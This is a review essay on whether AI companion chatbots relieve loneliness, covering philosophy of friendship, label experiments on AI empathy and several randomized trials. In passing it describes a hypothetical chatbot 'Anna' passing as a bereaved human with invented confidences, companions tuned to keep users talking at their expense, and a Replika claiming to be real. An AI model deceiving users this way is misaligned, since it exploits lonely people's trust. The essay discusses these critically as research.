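The most plausible answer is that a chatbot can ease loneliness by making someone feel heard, but cannot give them anyone they matter to, anyone they can help, or anyone who trusts them. Loneliness would then be like hunger, which sweetened water can dull while leaving a person undernourished.

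This answer raises another difficulty. If loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short, it is odd for it to fade while they still lack so much. It may fade only briefly, but then the signal returns and there is less reason to fear losing it. If it stays away, the critic must find some other harm. Baumeister and Leary suggested a possible one when they expected people who went without belonging to suffer in health or adjustment. All four arguments together would then imply that some long-term users stop feeling lonely and yet fare worse than equally contented people who have friends. If researchers looked carefully and found no such difference, it would be hard to maintain that the users had an unmet need.

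Thornton raises a similar issue by comparing AI empathy with a placebo, a treatment such as a sugar pill that has no active ingredient but makes some patients feel better because they expect it to. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) uses the comparison to suggest that even clear benefits may not justify turning to AI for empathy. The analogy makes some sense. Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, notes that placebo effects are especially strong in mental health care, where results depend on patients' expectations and on how competent and empathic the provider seems.

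But chatbots may not require deception, and the usual complaint against placebos is that a doctor has to deceive the patient. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people felt less lonely even when they knew they were talking to a machine. Feeling heard may also relieve loneliness directly, rather than as a placebo.

The placebo comparison is more useful for asking what remains wrong once someone feels better. A sugar pill that stops a headache gives the patient most of what they wanted, but one that stops the pain of a broken leg leaves the leg broken. Loneliness is more like the headache in Grohol's view, which treats it as mainly a lack of felt responsiveness, and more like the broken leg in Baumeister and Leary's theory.

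### Whether friendship requires mutual care

Philosophers were debating friendship with machines before chatbots could hold a good conversation. Many start from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships based on usefulness, pleasure, and each friend's character. Philosophers often call the last kind virtue friendship and regard it as the ideal.

John Danaher, one of the main defenders of robot friendship, set out the case against it in an essay for the think tank IEET. Virtue friends must share values and interests, be honest about who they are, meet as equals, and spend time together in varied circumstances. Critics say that a robot has no inner life, so it has no values to share, and that its signs of affection are tricks added by the manufacturer.

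Danaher's bolder reply is that people cannot see into their friends' minds either, and can only judge them by how they behave. If consistent behaviour is good enough between people, it would be arbitrary to refuse to count a robot that behaves equally well as a friend, according to the summary of the argument in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* Danaher's *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), which developed this position, holds that robots can plausibly be virtue friends and can also complement friendships between people.

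The more cautious reply is that robots do not have to meet the ideal of friendship. A tennis partner who lies about his job can still be a good tennis partner, and friendships based on use or pleasure do not need mutual care. Danaher's examples include Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot that had saved soldiers' lives in Iraq. After it was destroyed, the soldiers gave it a military funeral with a 21-gun salute.

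The cautious reply is convincing, but it concedes that something may be missing. The bolder reply confuses what friendship is with how people recognise it. Suppose a con artist spends a year winning an old man's trust and dies a week before he can take the man's savings. He behaved faultlessly, but he was never the old man's friend. Behaviour is also weaker evidence of feeling in a chatbot than in a person. People infer feelings in one another partly because they are the same kind of creature. Developers train chatbots on human writing and reward warm replies, so a chatbot would sound caring whether or not it cared.

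Weijers and Munn also use the example of a con artist to show that friends must wish each other well. But they don't think friends must have particular feelings. People with depersonalisation disorder, which can leave them feeling detached from their emotions, may be unable to feel love but can still be good friends. Weijers and Munn think friendship requires only good intentions on both sides and mostly rewarding interactions. An AI with the user's welfare among its goals could meet that standard, and they believe some Replika companions already do. Whether a companion meets it therefore depends heavily on what the company trains it to do. One trained to keep its user talking, even at the user's expense, would be closer to the con artist.

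Elder defends the value of mutual care by imagining a choice between two lives. In one, a person's friends are actors who pretend to care about them but never exploit or betray them. In the other, the friends really do care. The person forgets the choice after making it and never learns which life they have. Elder expects most people to choose the real friends, because they want others to actually care about them.

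One reader objected that the choice is biased because the two lives feel identical, so anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that real friendship matters will choose it. The reader also asked how something a person never experiences could make their life worse. Elder replied that the preference fits much else that people value in friendship, such as their friends' motives, and that the simplest explanation is that "we care that people care about us". Elder's inference is reasonable, but it does not show how much people care. Someone might prefer real friends to actors and still prefer actors to nobody. Elder accepts that deceiving a lonely nursing-home resident may sometimes be the least bad option, but insists that the deception is still morally bad.

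Pets show that company can be valuable without full mutual understanding. A dog does not understand its owner's account of a divorce, yet many people find its company a comfort. The roboticist Kate Darling, whose work Lott and Hasselberger discuss, argues that relationships with robots could also become a new and valuable kind. Lott and Hasselberger answer that a dog has a good of its own, so an owner who takes it out in the rain has improved its day and really looked after someone. A chatbot can reply intelligently about the divorce but does not benefit from a walk, so the value of a pet's company does not show that a chatbot can provide the same thing.

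In a doctoral thesis, Hornsby (2026) calls relationships with robots "quasi-friendships" and judges them less valuable than friendships between people.

### A year of messages

Suppose a woman whose sister has died joins an online forum and meets someone called Anna, who says she lost a sister too. They write to each other every evening for a year. Anna remembers the date of the funeral and describes her own bad days. The woman begins to sleep better, and in March she worries about Anna's operation, but she later learns that Anna is a chatbot.

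She gained a good deal from the exchange. Her evenings were easier, and putting her grief into words may have helped her understand it. Lott and Hasselberger describe a heartless vet who looks after animals well but only for the money. The animals still get better. The woman's relief in February was just as real, and learning the truth does not change that.

But nobody had given up an evening for her. A year of letters from a person would have been good evidence that Anna cared about her and might come if she asked. She may have relied on that, perhaps by deciding not to move nearer her son. She had worried about an operation that never happened, and the confidences she received in return for her own were invented. Elder would say she was worse off in this respect throughout the year, even while she was happy. Elder quotes Aristotle's view that someone deceived by a false friend has more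 cause to complain than someone cheated by a counterfeiter, because friendship is worth more than money.

When she finds out, she loses Anna, and she may grieve for her as she would for a friend. She also loses the expectations she had built on the friendship, and perhaps some of her trust in strangers who write kindly. Someone who believes that only experiences can make a life better or worse would say that the discovery caused all the harm and that not telling her would have been kinder, but few people would want others to make that decision for them.

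Even a defender of friendship with machines could object to what happened. Danaher's essay lists honesty among the conditions of virtue friendship, and Anna's dead sister was a lie. Weijers and Munn would presumably want to know who ran the program and why. A bereavement charity running it to help her might meet their requirement of good intentions, but a gang of fraudsters sending the same letters would not.

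Now suppose she had known from the first evening that Anna was a chatbot. She would have formed no false expectations and suffered no betrayal. Her evenings might still have been easier, though perhaps by less, and there would still have been nobody on the other side who cared about her. Most people who use Replika or ChatGPT for company know they are talking to a chatbot, so the examples of actors, con artists and counterfeit money count for less against those products than against a program that passes itself off as a person. A critic can still say that these users are missing something, but the chatbot has kept it from them only if they would otherwise have looked for it elsewhere.

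## Whether comfort loses its value when people know it comes from an AI

Most users know that their companion is a chatbot, and experiments suggest that people value kind words less when they believe an AI wrote them, but that most of the value remains. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason affects whether the loss is likely to disappear as people get used to AI.

### Separating the words from the label

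If someone prefers a friend's message to a chatbot's, the reason may be the wording or the knowledge that a friend wrote it. To separate the two, researchers vary who wrote a message independently of who recipients are told wrote it. Some people receive an AI's message labeled as a person's, and others receive a person's message labeled as an AI's.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, used this design. They asked 501 people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat then wrote a reply of similar length, meant to make the person feel understood. Of the original participants, 456 came back to read their replies and rated how heard they felt from 1 to 7. The approximate averages below are calculated from a re-analysis of the team's open data in a Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*.

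| True author | Told that a person wrote it | Told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Person | 5.5 | 4.8 |

The two figures in each column share a label, so the gap between them reflects the quality of the words. The AI's words scored about 0.6 points higher. Reading across a row shows the effect of belief about the source, because the words come from the same kind of author. The AI label lowered the score by about 0.7 points (0.5 SD), equally for both authors.

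Outside the laboratory, most replies are labeled correctly, so the everyday comparison is between AI replies labeled as AI (5.4) and human replies labeled as human (5.5). These scores did not differ significantly. In a 2024 University of Southern California news release, the team said the two effects essentially cancelled out. But the human replies came from untrained strangers, and the margin of error means that human replies could still score higher by about a third of a standard deviation.

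### Identical replies with different labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on the label, with nine studies and 6,282 people. The studies concentrated on the top row of the table. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label varied.

In the first study, 725 participants described a recent emotional experience, supposedly to either an AI or another participant, and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Those who thought a person had replied rated the reply 0.34 SD more empathic. With a gap of that size, a random member of the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random member of the "AI" group about 60% of the time. The gap was 0.43 SD on a measure of shared warmth, energy and trust. Across the studies, when people thought the reply was human, they also felt more supported and had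 more positive and fewer negative emotions. The pattern held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

How much an AI label lowered a reply's empathy rating depended on what the reply offered. Researchers prompted an AI to write replies that emphasised understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person's welfare. According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, participants rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI. They rated the sharing and caring replies as more empathic when they believed a person had written them.

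Among people told that a human had replied, those who thought an AI had helped also found the reply less empathic and less supportive. This doesn't prove that suspicion lowered the ratings, since a bland reply might both disappoint readers and make them suspect an AI. For stronger evidence, Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, told some readers that a human and an AI had produced medical advice together. These readers rated it 0.26 SD less empathic than readers who thought it was purely human, almost the same reduction as for advice labelled as purely AI.

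Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the opening study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (2025). The 272 people in the analysis found the reply very empathic under either label, rating it an average of 9.2 out of 10 if they thought it was from a human and 8.5 if they thought it was from an AI, a gap of 0.47 SD. The gap was again clearer for sharing and caring than for understanding. The effect of suspicion was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was much smaller than in the original study.

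### A partial disagreement

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found much weaker evidence of a penalty. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4, chosen because earlier readers had thought they sounded human. In their first experiment, 641 people each rated five pieces and preferred the AI's advice by 0.41 SD. The label had no significant effect on any measure.

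However, 288 of the 931 people recruited could not correctly recall what they had been told, and the team excluded them. Because so many people missed the label, the experiment was a weak test of its effect. In a second experiment with 500 people, the label appeared on every page with a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 SD and ratings of emotional empathy (the impression that the author had felt something similar) by 0.21 SD. It did not significantly lower ratings of understanding or of the motivation to help.

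These results agree with those of Rubin and colleagues in direction but not in size. The two studies also conflict over care, where Rubin and colleagues found a penalty and Festor and colleagues found no clear one. This may be because Festor and colleagues' participants were judging advice to an imaginary friend. They had confided nothing and were not hoping that anyone would care about them, so learning that the author was an AI may have mattered less to them. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the experiments also used different questions and texts.

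### Choosing a person anyway

*AI-Generated Empathy*, by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, reviews 23 studies and summarizes the literature as of mid-2026. The four include a critic of AI empathy and one of its best-known defenders. They agree that people find AI-written text more empathic than human-written text but rate it lower when they believe an AI wrote it. They also describe a paradox in which people tend to prefer human empathy even when they rate the AI's more highly or have to wait for a person.

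Rubin and colleagues tested this by offering participants an immediate AI reply or a human one after a delay. Many chose to wait, mostly because they expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings or care more. Those who chose the AI mainly wanted a quick answer or were curious. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier account of five of the studies, reports that some participants were willing to wait up to two years. People willing to wait that long are not seeking immediate comfort, and may have been expressing a principle.

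Some people gave up an immediate AI reply to have a human read what they had written, even though the human would not answer. The quality of the reply cannot explain this choice, since they would not receive one. They must have valued a person's attention for itself, or disliked the AI enough to prefer no reply.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose repeatedly between correctly labeled human and AI replies. In four studies, participants chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time, a consistent but not strong preference. In the most realistic study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives. 48% of participants mostly chose a human, 26% mostly chose the AI, and the rest divided their choices equally.

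They then rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale for empathy and feeling heard. Yin and colleagues had found no such lead when replies were correctly labeled, but Wenger and colleagues used a newer model, ChatGPT-4o. Their participants also rated only replies from a source they had picked, which may have helped the AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also points to choice as an explanation. The AI's lead also depended on who wrote the human replies. It was over 0.8 points when the writers were undergraduate research assistants, but only about 0.2 when the replies were a selection of high-quality ones, some by trained crisis workers.

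### Prejudice or sound judgement

People may value comfort less when they know it comes from an AI because they are prejudiced against machines, in which case the penalty will fade as they become familiar with them. Or they may be judging correctly, as Perry argues, that a message from an AI is no evidence that they matter to anyone. The two explanations imply different drops in ratings, both in which ratings should fall and for whom.

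If the penalty is a prejudice, the AI label should lower ratings even on qualities that don't depend on who wrote the reply. Yin and colleagues asked people whether the reply accurately summarised what they had said. People could check this against their own story, yet the AI label lowered their ratings of accuracy by about 0.3 points. In the study of medical advice, the label lowered ratings of reliability as much as ratings of empathy. Doubting an AI's medical advice may be sensible, but that doubt isn't about whether the author cares.

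Evidence also suggests that the label's effect doesn't depend entirely on people believing it. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people found a chatbot more comforting when the researchers introduced it as a person, although most of them suspected that it was a chatbot. A considered judgement about what a message reveals should depend on who people think wrote it, so this suggests that some of the effect is more automatic.

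If people are right to value comfort less when they know it comes from an AI, the penalty should be largest for things that require someone on the other side, and it broadly is. In Yin and colleagues' data, the AI label lowered ratings of connection to the responder by 0.9 points, about three times its effect on ratings of accuracy. The results from Rubin and colleagues are stronger evidence, because a general dislike of machines should also have lowered ratings of replies that expressed understanding.

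The evidence on effort is mixed. Wenger and colleagues found that people thought more effort had gone into the AI replies, which counts against the view that people discount AI empathy because it is effortless. Participants may, however, have been judging how careful the reply looked, or answering as if the AI were a person. In two of the studies, perceived effort raised ratings more for human replies than for AI ones, as one would expect if recipients can infer something from effort only when a person makes it.

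Both readings seem partly right. The drop in ratings of accuracy looks like prejudice, while the larger drop for shared feeling and care looks more like a judgement about what an AI can offer. *The illusion of empathy* provides a useful comparison between an AI and a human who writes for somebody else. Participants read a note to a woman in hospital and then learned that her friend had written it herself, used ChatGPT, or asked a florist to write it. If readers mind the florist as much as ChatGPT, their objection is that the friend did not write the note. If they mind only ChatGPT, prejudice is more likely. The first study had only 20 people in each of its six groups, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

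### Whether the penalty will fade

In the 2024 experiment, the penalty was smaller among people with positive attitudes to AI, and Wakslak wondered whether such attitudes would spread with experience. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also suggest that attitudes to empathic AI can improve with time. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so a smaller penalty among them does not show that using AI reduces the penalty.

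Comparisons between years are also inconclusive. Festor and colleagues suggest that they found a weak penalty because the public might have become used to friendly AI text. Yet Zhao found a somewhat larger gap in late 2025 than Rubin and colleagues had found with an older model. Zhao's sample was small and its participants were considerably older, so this is not good evidence that the penalty is growing. The 2026 paper on chosen support reports that receiving AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it, but what people prefer is a different measure from how much an AI label lowers their ratings.

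A better test would follow new users for a year and occasionally show them identical replies labelled as coming from a person or an AI. The prejudice reading would gain support if the whole penalty disappeared, including the part for care, and the other reading would gain support if ratings of accuracy recovered but the penalty for care remained. Some doubt would remain even if the whole penalty disappeared, because people can stop thinking about a fact they were right to care about. The researchers would also need to ask users whether they thought a kind reply showed that they mattered to anyone.

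### From single messages to relationships

Like the loneliness experiments, these studies mostly compare an AI with strangers. A stranger's kind reply is little evidence of who will help next month, so it loses little value if it turns out to come from an AI. The same words from a sister after a frightening diagnosis would suggest that she might come to the hospital. Ratings of single messages may therefore greatly underestimate the difference between a chatbot and someone close.

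They may also overestimate how much the label bothers regular users. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year chose it and knew from the start that it was an AI, so a note saying that an AI wrote the reply would tell them nothing new. Wenger and colleagues raise both problems, asking how AI empathy would compare with empathy from a person the recipient knows, and how its value would change with repeated use.

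Whether people believe they are talking to an AI may matter less even within a single longer conversation. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite a study in which people benefited from 25 minutes of emotional disclosure whether they thought their partner was a person or an AI. Belief also made little difference in a 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. Some of the benefit may come from putting a problem into words, which people do themselves. But people can enjoy a conversation with an AI and still know that nobody would wonder about them if they stopped writing.

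## Whether repeated chatbot use reduces loneliness

In four randomized trials, researchers tracked the loneliness of people who used a chatbot regularly for two to six weeks. Three teams found no drop in loneliness that they could attribute to the chatbot. The fourth found a small drop, but the app it tested encourages users to spend time with other people.

### A fellow student or a chatbot

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, made the most direct comparison with human company. They recruited 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university, since many people at that stage have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen first-year student every day, others texted a chatbot called "Sam", and the rest wrote one sentence a day about their lives. The researchers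 included the writing group to check whether daily writing alone was enough to help.

The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to listen actively, validate students' feelings and express care without judging them. Fisher writes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that the instructions also described Sam as an AI friend rather than a human peer and told it not to press students to talk about themselves. Everyone in the two texting groups had to send at least one meaningful message a day, and they exchanged eight to ten messages daily.

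Students completed the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student. It fell by about 2% among those who texted Sam, a chatbot built to be caring, and by the same amount among those who wrote fourteen sentences in a journal over the two weeks.

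Students felt less negative after texting Sam than the journal group did after writing, and texting a fellow student had much the same effect. But only students with a human partner felt more positive, according to Metko's summary of the trial for the newsletter BrainPost, which reports the same pattern for loneliness. Li and colleagues concluded that the relief Sam gave was "not durable enough to shift people's overall sense of loneliness over time".

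### What the fellow students had to offer

In the messages the team analysed, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did and engaged more with what students wrote. But the students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026).

Li suspects that students who texted a chatbot missed having someone to support in return, however much support they received. According to UBC Psychology, Li links giving and receiving support to the feeling that one matters. The result fits the argument that people need to care for someone as well as receive care, but it doesn't prove that argument, because nobody assigned students to give more or less support. A student who liked her partner would probably both write more kindly and feel less lonely.

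In the single-chat experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, feeling heard was associated with most of the relief from loneliness. Sam's messages contained more of what makes people feel heard than the students' messages did, yet Sam's users ended up no less lonely than people who kept a diary. They may have discounted Sam's kindness because they knew it came from an AI. Or feeling heard may make people feel better for a short while without giving them a sense of belonging.

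Li and colleagues suggest two further explanations. A student who gets a thoughtful message in the middle of exams can infer that the sender put the friendship ahead of other commitments, which is close to Perry's argument about what people give up to empathize. A fellow student can also pass on an invitation to a study session or a volleyball team. If texting helped in this way, it worked partly by leading students to other people, and no chatbot could match that just by writing better messages. Pairing students at distant universities, who would be unlikely to meet, would help show how much invitations matter.

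The chat rooms stayed open for a week after the study, and Fisher reports that 33% of the students with a human partner kept texting, compared with 14% of those with Sam. In the human group, 37% exchanged contact details. These figures are impressive for strangers whom a researcher had paired two weeks earlier, although most pairs did not stay in touch.

### How much the student trial can prove

De Freitas objects to the comparison because the human pairs met briefly face to face before they started texting, which nobody can do with Sam, and because it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

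The meeting is a flaw if the aim is to compare a person's texts with a chatbot's, because a few minutes in the same room give two people something in common and let them picture each other's faces. It matters less if the aim is to find out whether a chatbot can replace human company, since people have usually met their friends. The meeting also can't explain why Sam did no better than the journal.

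Poor memory may not explain why relief from loneliness fails to build up with repeated chatbot use. Forgetting earlier conversations could make a chatbot a worse companion, but the relief did not build up in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment either, even though they gave their chatbot a memory.

The researchers point out that most of the students were not very lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement. First-year students are also surrounded by possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks a companion might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults. The team also stresses that its results don't show that chatbots are harmful or make anyone lonelier.

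The trial also had only about 100 students in each group, so the researchers could easily have missed a benefit of 0.1 SD over the journal. They can fairly rule out that Sam had a large, lasting effect on students like these.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Sam was a restrained chatbot, and Fisher doubts whether the findings apply to commercial companions, which may be designed to foster attachment. Fisher's own Replika "boyfriend" sometimes insists that it is real and has offered to introduce Fisher to its mother.

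*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika with 183 adults, aged 18 to 72, recruited through a website for paid research participants. One group chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The other spent the same time on *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished the study did their task an average of 6.6 days a week, so people ignoring the app can't explain the results.

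Participants completed the full 20-item UCLA scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness at any point. They also did not differ in "social health", an 18-item measure covering friendships, family relationships and support in a crisis, or in the effect they reported on their relationships. However, with fewer than 80 people in each group, a comparison of their scores would usually miss a difference as small as 0.2 SD.

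The only difference was that on days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for connection, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for the word-game group. The gap was gone by day 21. The stronger desire is some evidence against the theory that chatbots relieve the loneliness that would otherwise lead people to seek company, since that theory predicts a weaker desire. But the questions were about wanting "someone to talk to", support or company, without specifying a human, so some participants may have been looking forward to Replika.

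### Seeing the chatbot as human

Guingrich and Graziano had expected the effects to depend on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a machine. They asked participants how much they thought Replika could feel pain or love, plan, remember, or be conscious, and how humanlike it seemed. People who wanted company more on day 1 later anthropomorphized Replika more (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but loneliness on day 1 was almost unrelated to later anthropomorphism (0.03). The researchers suggest that the wish to connect leads people to see a mind in the machine, and that a person can be lonely without feeling that wish.

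Participants who anthropomorphized Replika more also reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly for the better. In a mediation analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company at the start and reporting an effect on one's relationships. Guingrich and Graziano take this as evidence that people who treat a chatbot as a person practise social habits with it and carry them over to family and friends.

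The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence from the random assignment. Nobody was assigned to anthropomorphize, and both measures record opinions about Replika. A man who enjoys the app may call it humanlike and also credit it with helping his marriage. The researchers found no relationship between anthropomorphism and scores on the social health scale, which never mentions Replika. Some people even attributed human qualities to the word games, and those who did so more also tended to say that the games had affected their social lives.

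Four weeks after the study, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept up their daily task. Of the 65 in each group who answered, 14 (22%) had kept using Replika and 40 (62%) had kept playing the word games. Only six were still using Replika when surveyed, while 26 were still playing. Ten minutes a day for three weeks therefore did not create a habit in most people, and Replika was less habit-forming than the word games. This finding may not hold for people who install a companion chatbot because they want one, since the participants had not sought one out.

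### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the four trials, which came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers varied how participants communicated (by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one) and what they talked about (personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked), which made nine conditions.

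The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small effects of these conditions, including an apparent advantage for the expressive voice in reducing loneliness. The latest version, revised in October 2025, reports no significant effects of the conditions on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Many news stories about the trial appeared before this revision.

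Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This result attracted the most attention, but it does not establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. The team assigned participants a voice and a topic but let them decide how long to use the chatbot beyond the required minutes, so heavy and light users may have differed in many ways before the study began.

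The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for what happened to them during the month. Suppose a woman is not lonely on day 1, but her partner leaves her in the second week. She spends long evenings talking to ChatGPT about the break-up and ends the month lonelier than most participants. Even if the conversations helped her, her figures look the same as those of someone whom heavy use has made lonely, and adjusting for her starting score doesn't change that. Fang has warned against concluding that more use will necessarily do harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

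To find out whether heavier use makes people lonelier, researchers would have to assign how much people use chatbots. Zhao and colleagues did something similar in a trial of giving up AI assistants, and found that giving them up slightly reduced loneliness.

The MIT and OpenAI trial also had no group without a chatbot. In the first version, participants were on average very slightly less lonely after four weeks, but the same might have happened to people who never opened ChatGPT, perhaps because the season changed or they enjoyed taking part in a study. Without such a group, the trial also cannot show that ChatGPT failed to help, because comparing the nine conditions would give the same result if they had all reduced loneliness equally.

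The comparison is some evidence that confiding in a chatbot does not bring lasting relief from loneliness. If it did, people assigned to talk about personal matters should have ended the month less lonely than people assigned to other topics. With over 300 people discussing each kind of topic, a substantial advantage would probably have shown up. The test is imperfect because chatting about history or recipes can also be a form of company, and because people used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average.

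### An app that sends people back to each other

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report the one positive result. They gave some of 486 students at three American colleges an app called Flourish and told them to use it at least twice a week for six weeks. The others went on a waiting list. Both groups became less lonely over the term, but loneliness fell slightly faster among students with the app, and their sense of belonging also grew.

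Flourish includes a chatbot named Sunnie, which asks users how they feel, discusses it with them and then recommends an activity, such as taking a walk, writing a journal entry, paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. The researchers suspect that the activities involving other people contributed to the fall in loneliness. If so, Sunnie worked more by encouraging users to spend time with other people than by substituting for their company.

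The evidence for the benefit is fairly weak. The difference in loneliness was only just statistically significant, and the team tested more than a dozen outcomes, which made it more likely that some would reach significance by chance. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that comparing app users with people on a waiting list cannot separate the app's effects from those of feeling supported or expecting to improve. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish, and their fellow researcher De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it.

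### Why the results differ

The table sets these trials beside the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues that found momentary relief.

| Study | Compared with | Length | Loneliness measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single chat | Texting a stranger, YouTube, doing nothing | 15 minutes | Three UCLA questions just before and after | Fell by 0.25 SD, about as much as with a stranger |
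| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | Rating one's loneliness once a day | 1 week | Ratings before and after each chat | Fell after every chat, but the benefit did not build up |
| Li and colleagues | Texting a fellow student, writing a journal | 2 weeks | UCLA scale before the study and on day 15 | Fell by about 2% with the chatbot or journal and 9% with a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 3 weeks | 20-item UCLA scale, four times | No significant difference |
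| Fang and colleagues | Other ways of using the same chatbot | 4 weeks | Short UCLA scale at the start and end | No significant difference between conditions |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Loneliness scale every two weeks | Fell slightly faster with the app |

Most of the disagreement comes from when studies measured loneliness. In the week-long experiment, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 after each chat. If that relief lasted for two of a person's sixteen waking hours, their average loneliness over the day would be about 0.7 points, or 0.025 SD, lower, and a study would need thousands of people in each group to detect the difference. A chatbot could therefore help every evening for a month without visibly changing anyone's general level of loneliness.

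Texting a fellow student also took up only a small part of the day, yet it lowered students' scores on a loneliness scale they filled in after the two weeks ended. The benefit seems to have lasted between messages, perhaps because students knew that another person was thinking of them, or simply because they now knew somebody on campus.

The kind of question also matters. Asking people how lonely they feel right now, a minute after a pleasant chat, can easily pick up the chat's effect. The UCLA scale measures how often people feel lonely, so one good evening should barely affect the score. In their year-long survey, Folk and Dunn, who also worked on the student trial, linked chatbot use to later emotional isolation but not to a loss of social connection. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes social connection as the more stable of the two.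 A stable measure can hide small changes in either direction. But the UCLA scale's insensitivity can't fully explain Sam's poor result, because the same scale showed an improvement in the students who texted each other.

The comparison group accounts for much of the rest. In the single-chat experiment, people who did nothing became lonelier, which made the chatbot look better. Writing a journal and playing word games are more demanding comparisons, since they give people something to do and perhaps a small sense of achievement. If Li and colleagues had used a waiting list instead of a journal, and people on it had stayed equally lonely, the 2% fall with Sam might have looked like a modest benefit. The positive result for Flourish came from that kind of comparison.

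Comparisons between chatbots and people change with duration. De Freitas and colleagues found no detectable difference between the effects of a chatbot and a stranger on loneliness after 15 minutes. Over two weeks, the fellow student became less of a stranger, while the chatbot, Sam, stayed the same. Baumeister and Leary expected new relationships to take time, and the human pairs seem to have begun forming them.

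The trials offer little evidence that chatbots simply need more time than people do to reduce loneliness. The Replika users were no less lonely than the word-game players after one, two or three weeks, and Kirk and colleagues also found no overall effect on wellbeing in their British trial. Newer models might do better than the ones in these studies, especially if they remember more. More empathic wording seems less likely to help, since Sam's was already more empathic than the students'.

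Running the same trials for longer might not settle the question, because most people given a chatbot by a researcher stop using it when the study ends, while those who keep one for years chose it themselves. A company that makes a companion app could learn more from a trial in which everyone wants a companion. It could delay access by several months for a random selection of the people who sign up, then compare their loneliness with that of the others just before the delay ends.

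## Whether AI use reduces or devalues contact with people

AI use could replace contact that people would otherwise have had with each other, which researchers call displacement. It could also make that contact less satisfying without reducing it. For example, a man might ask ChatGPT how to fix a leaking tap instead of ringing his father. Or he might still ring, but find the call less satisfying because his father seems slow and argumentative compared with ChatGPT.

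### Questions that no longer go to people

AI can reduce contact between people even when nobody treats it as a friend, because much everyday contact starts with a practical question. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities. Thirteen said that when students asked each other for help, the help now often came from AI. Some asked ChatGPT a classmate's question and passed on the answer. One said that a student who admits to struggling will probably hear "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead." Another missed the camaraderie of suffering through an assignment with a friend, but no longer asked friends about problems that ChatGPT could solve.

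Some of this contact was unwelcome. Students often avoid asking for help because they fear looking foolish or being a burden, and one student said that nobody has to be polite to ChatGPT.

One student had never used AI, but when she asked friends for help, they gave her code from ChatGPT. People can therefore lose human contact through other people's AI use as well as their own. We can learn how this happens from seventeen interviews, but we can't estimate how common it is.

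### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues tested displacement directly in a trial that had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it mostly for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked participants' accounts for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

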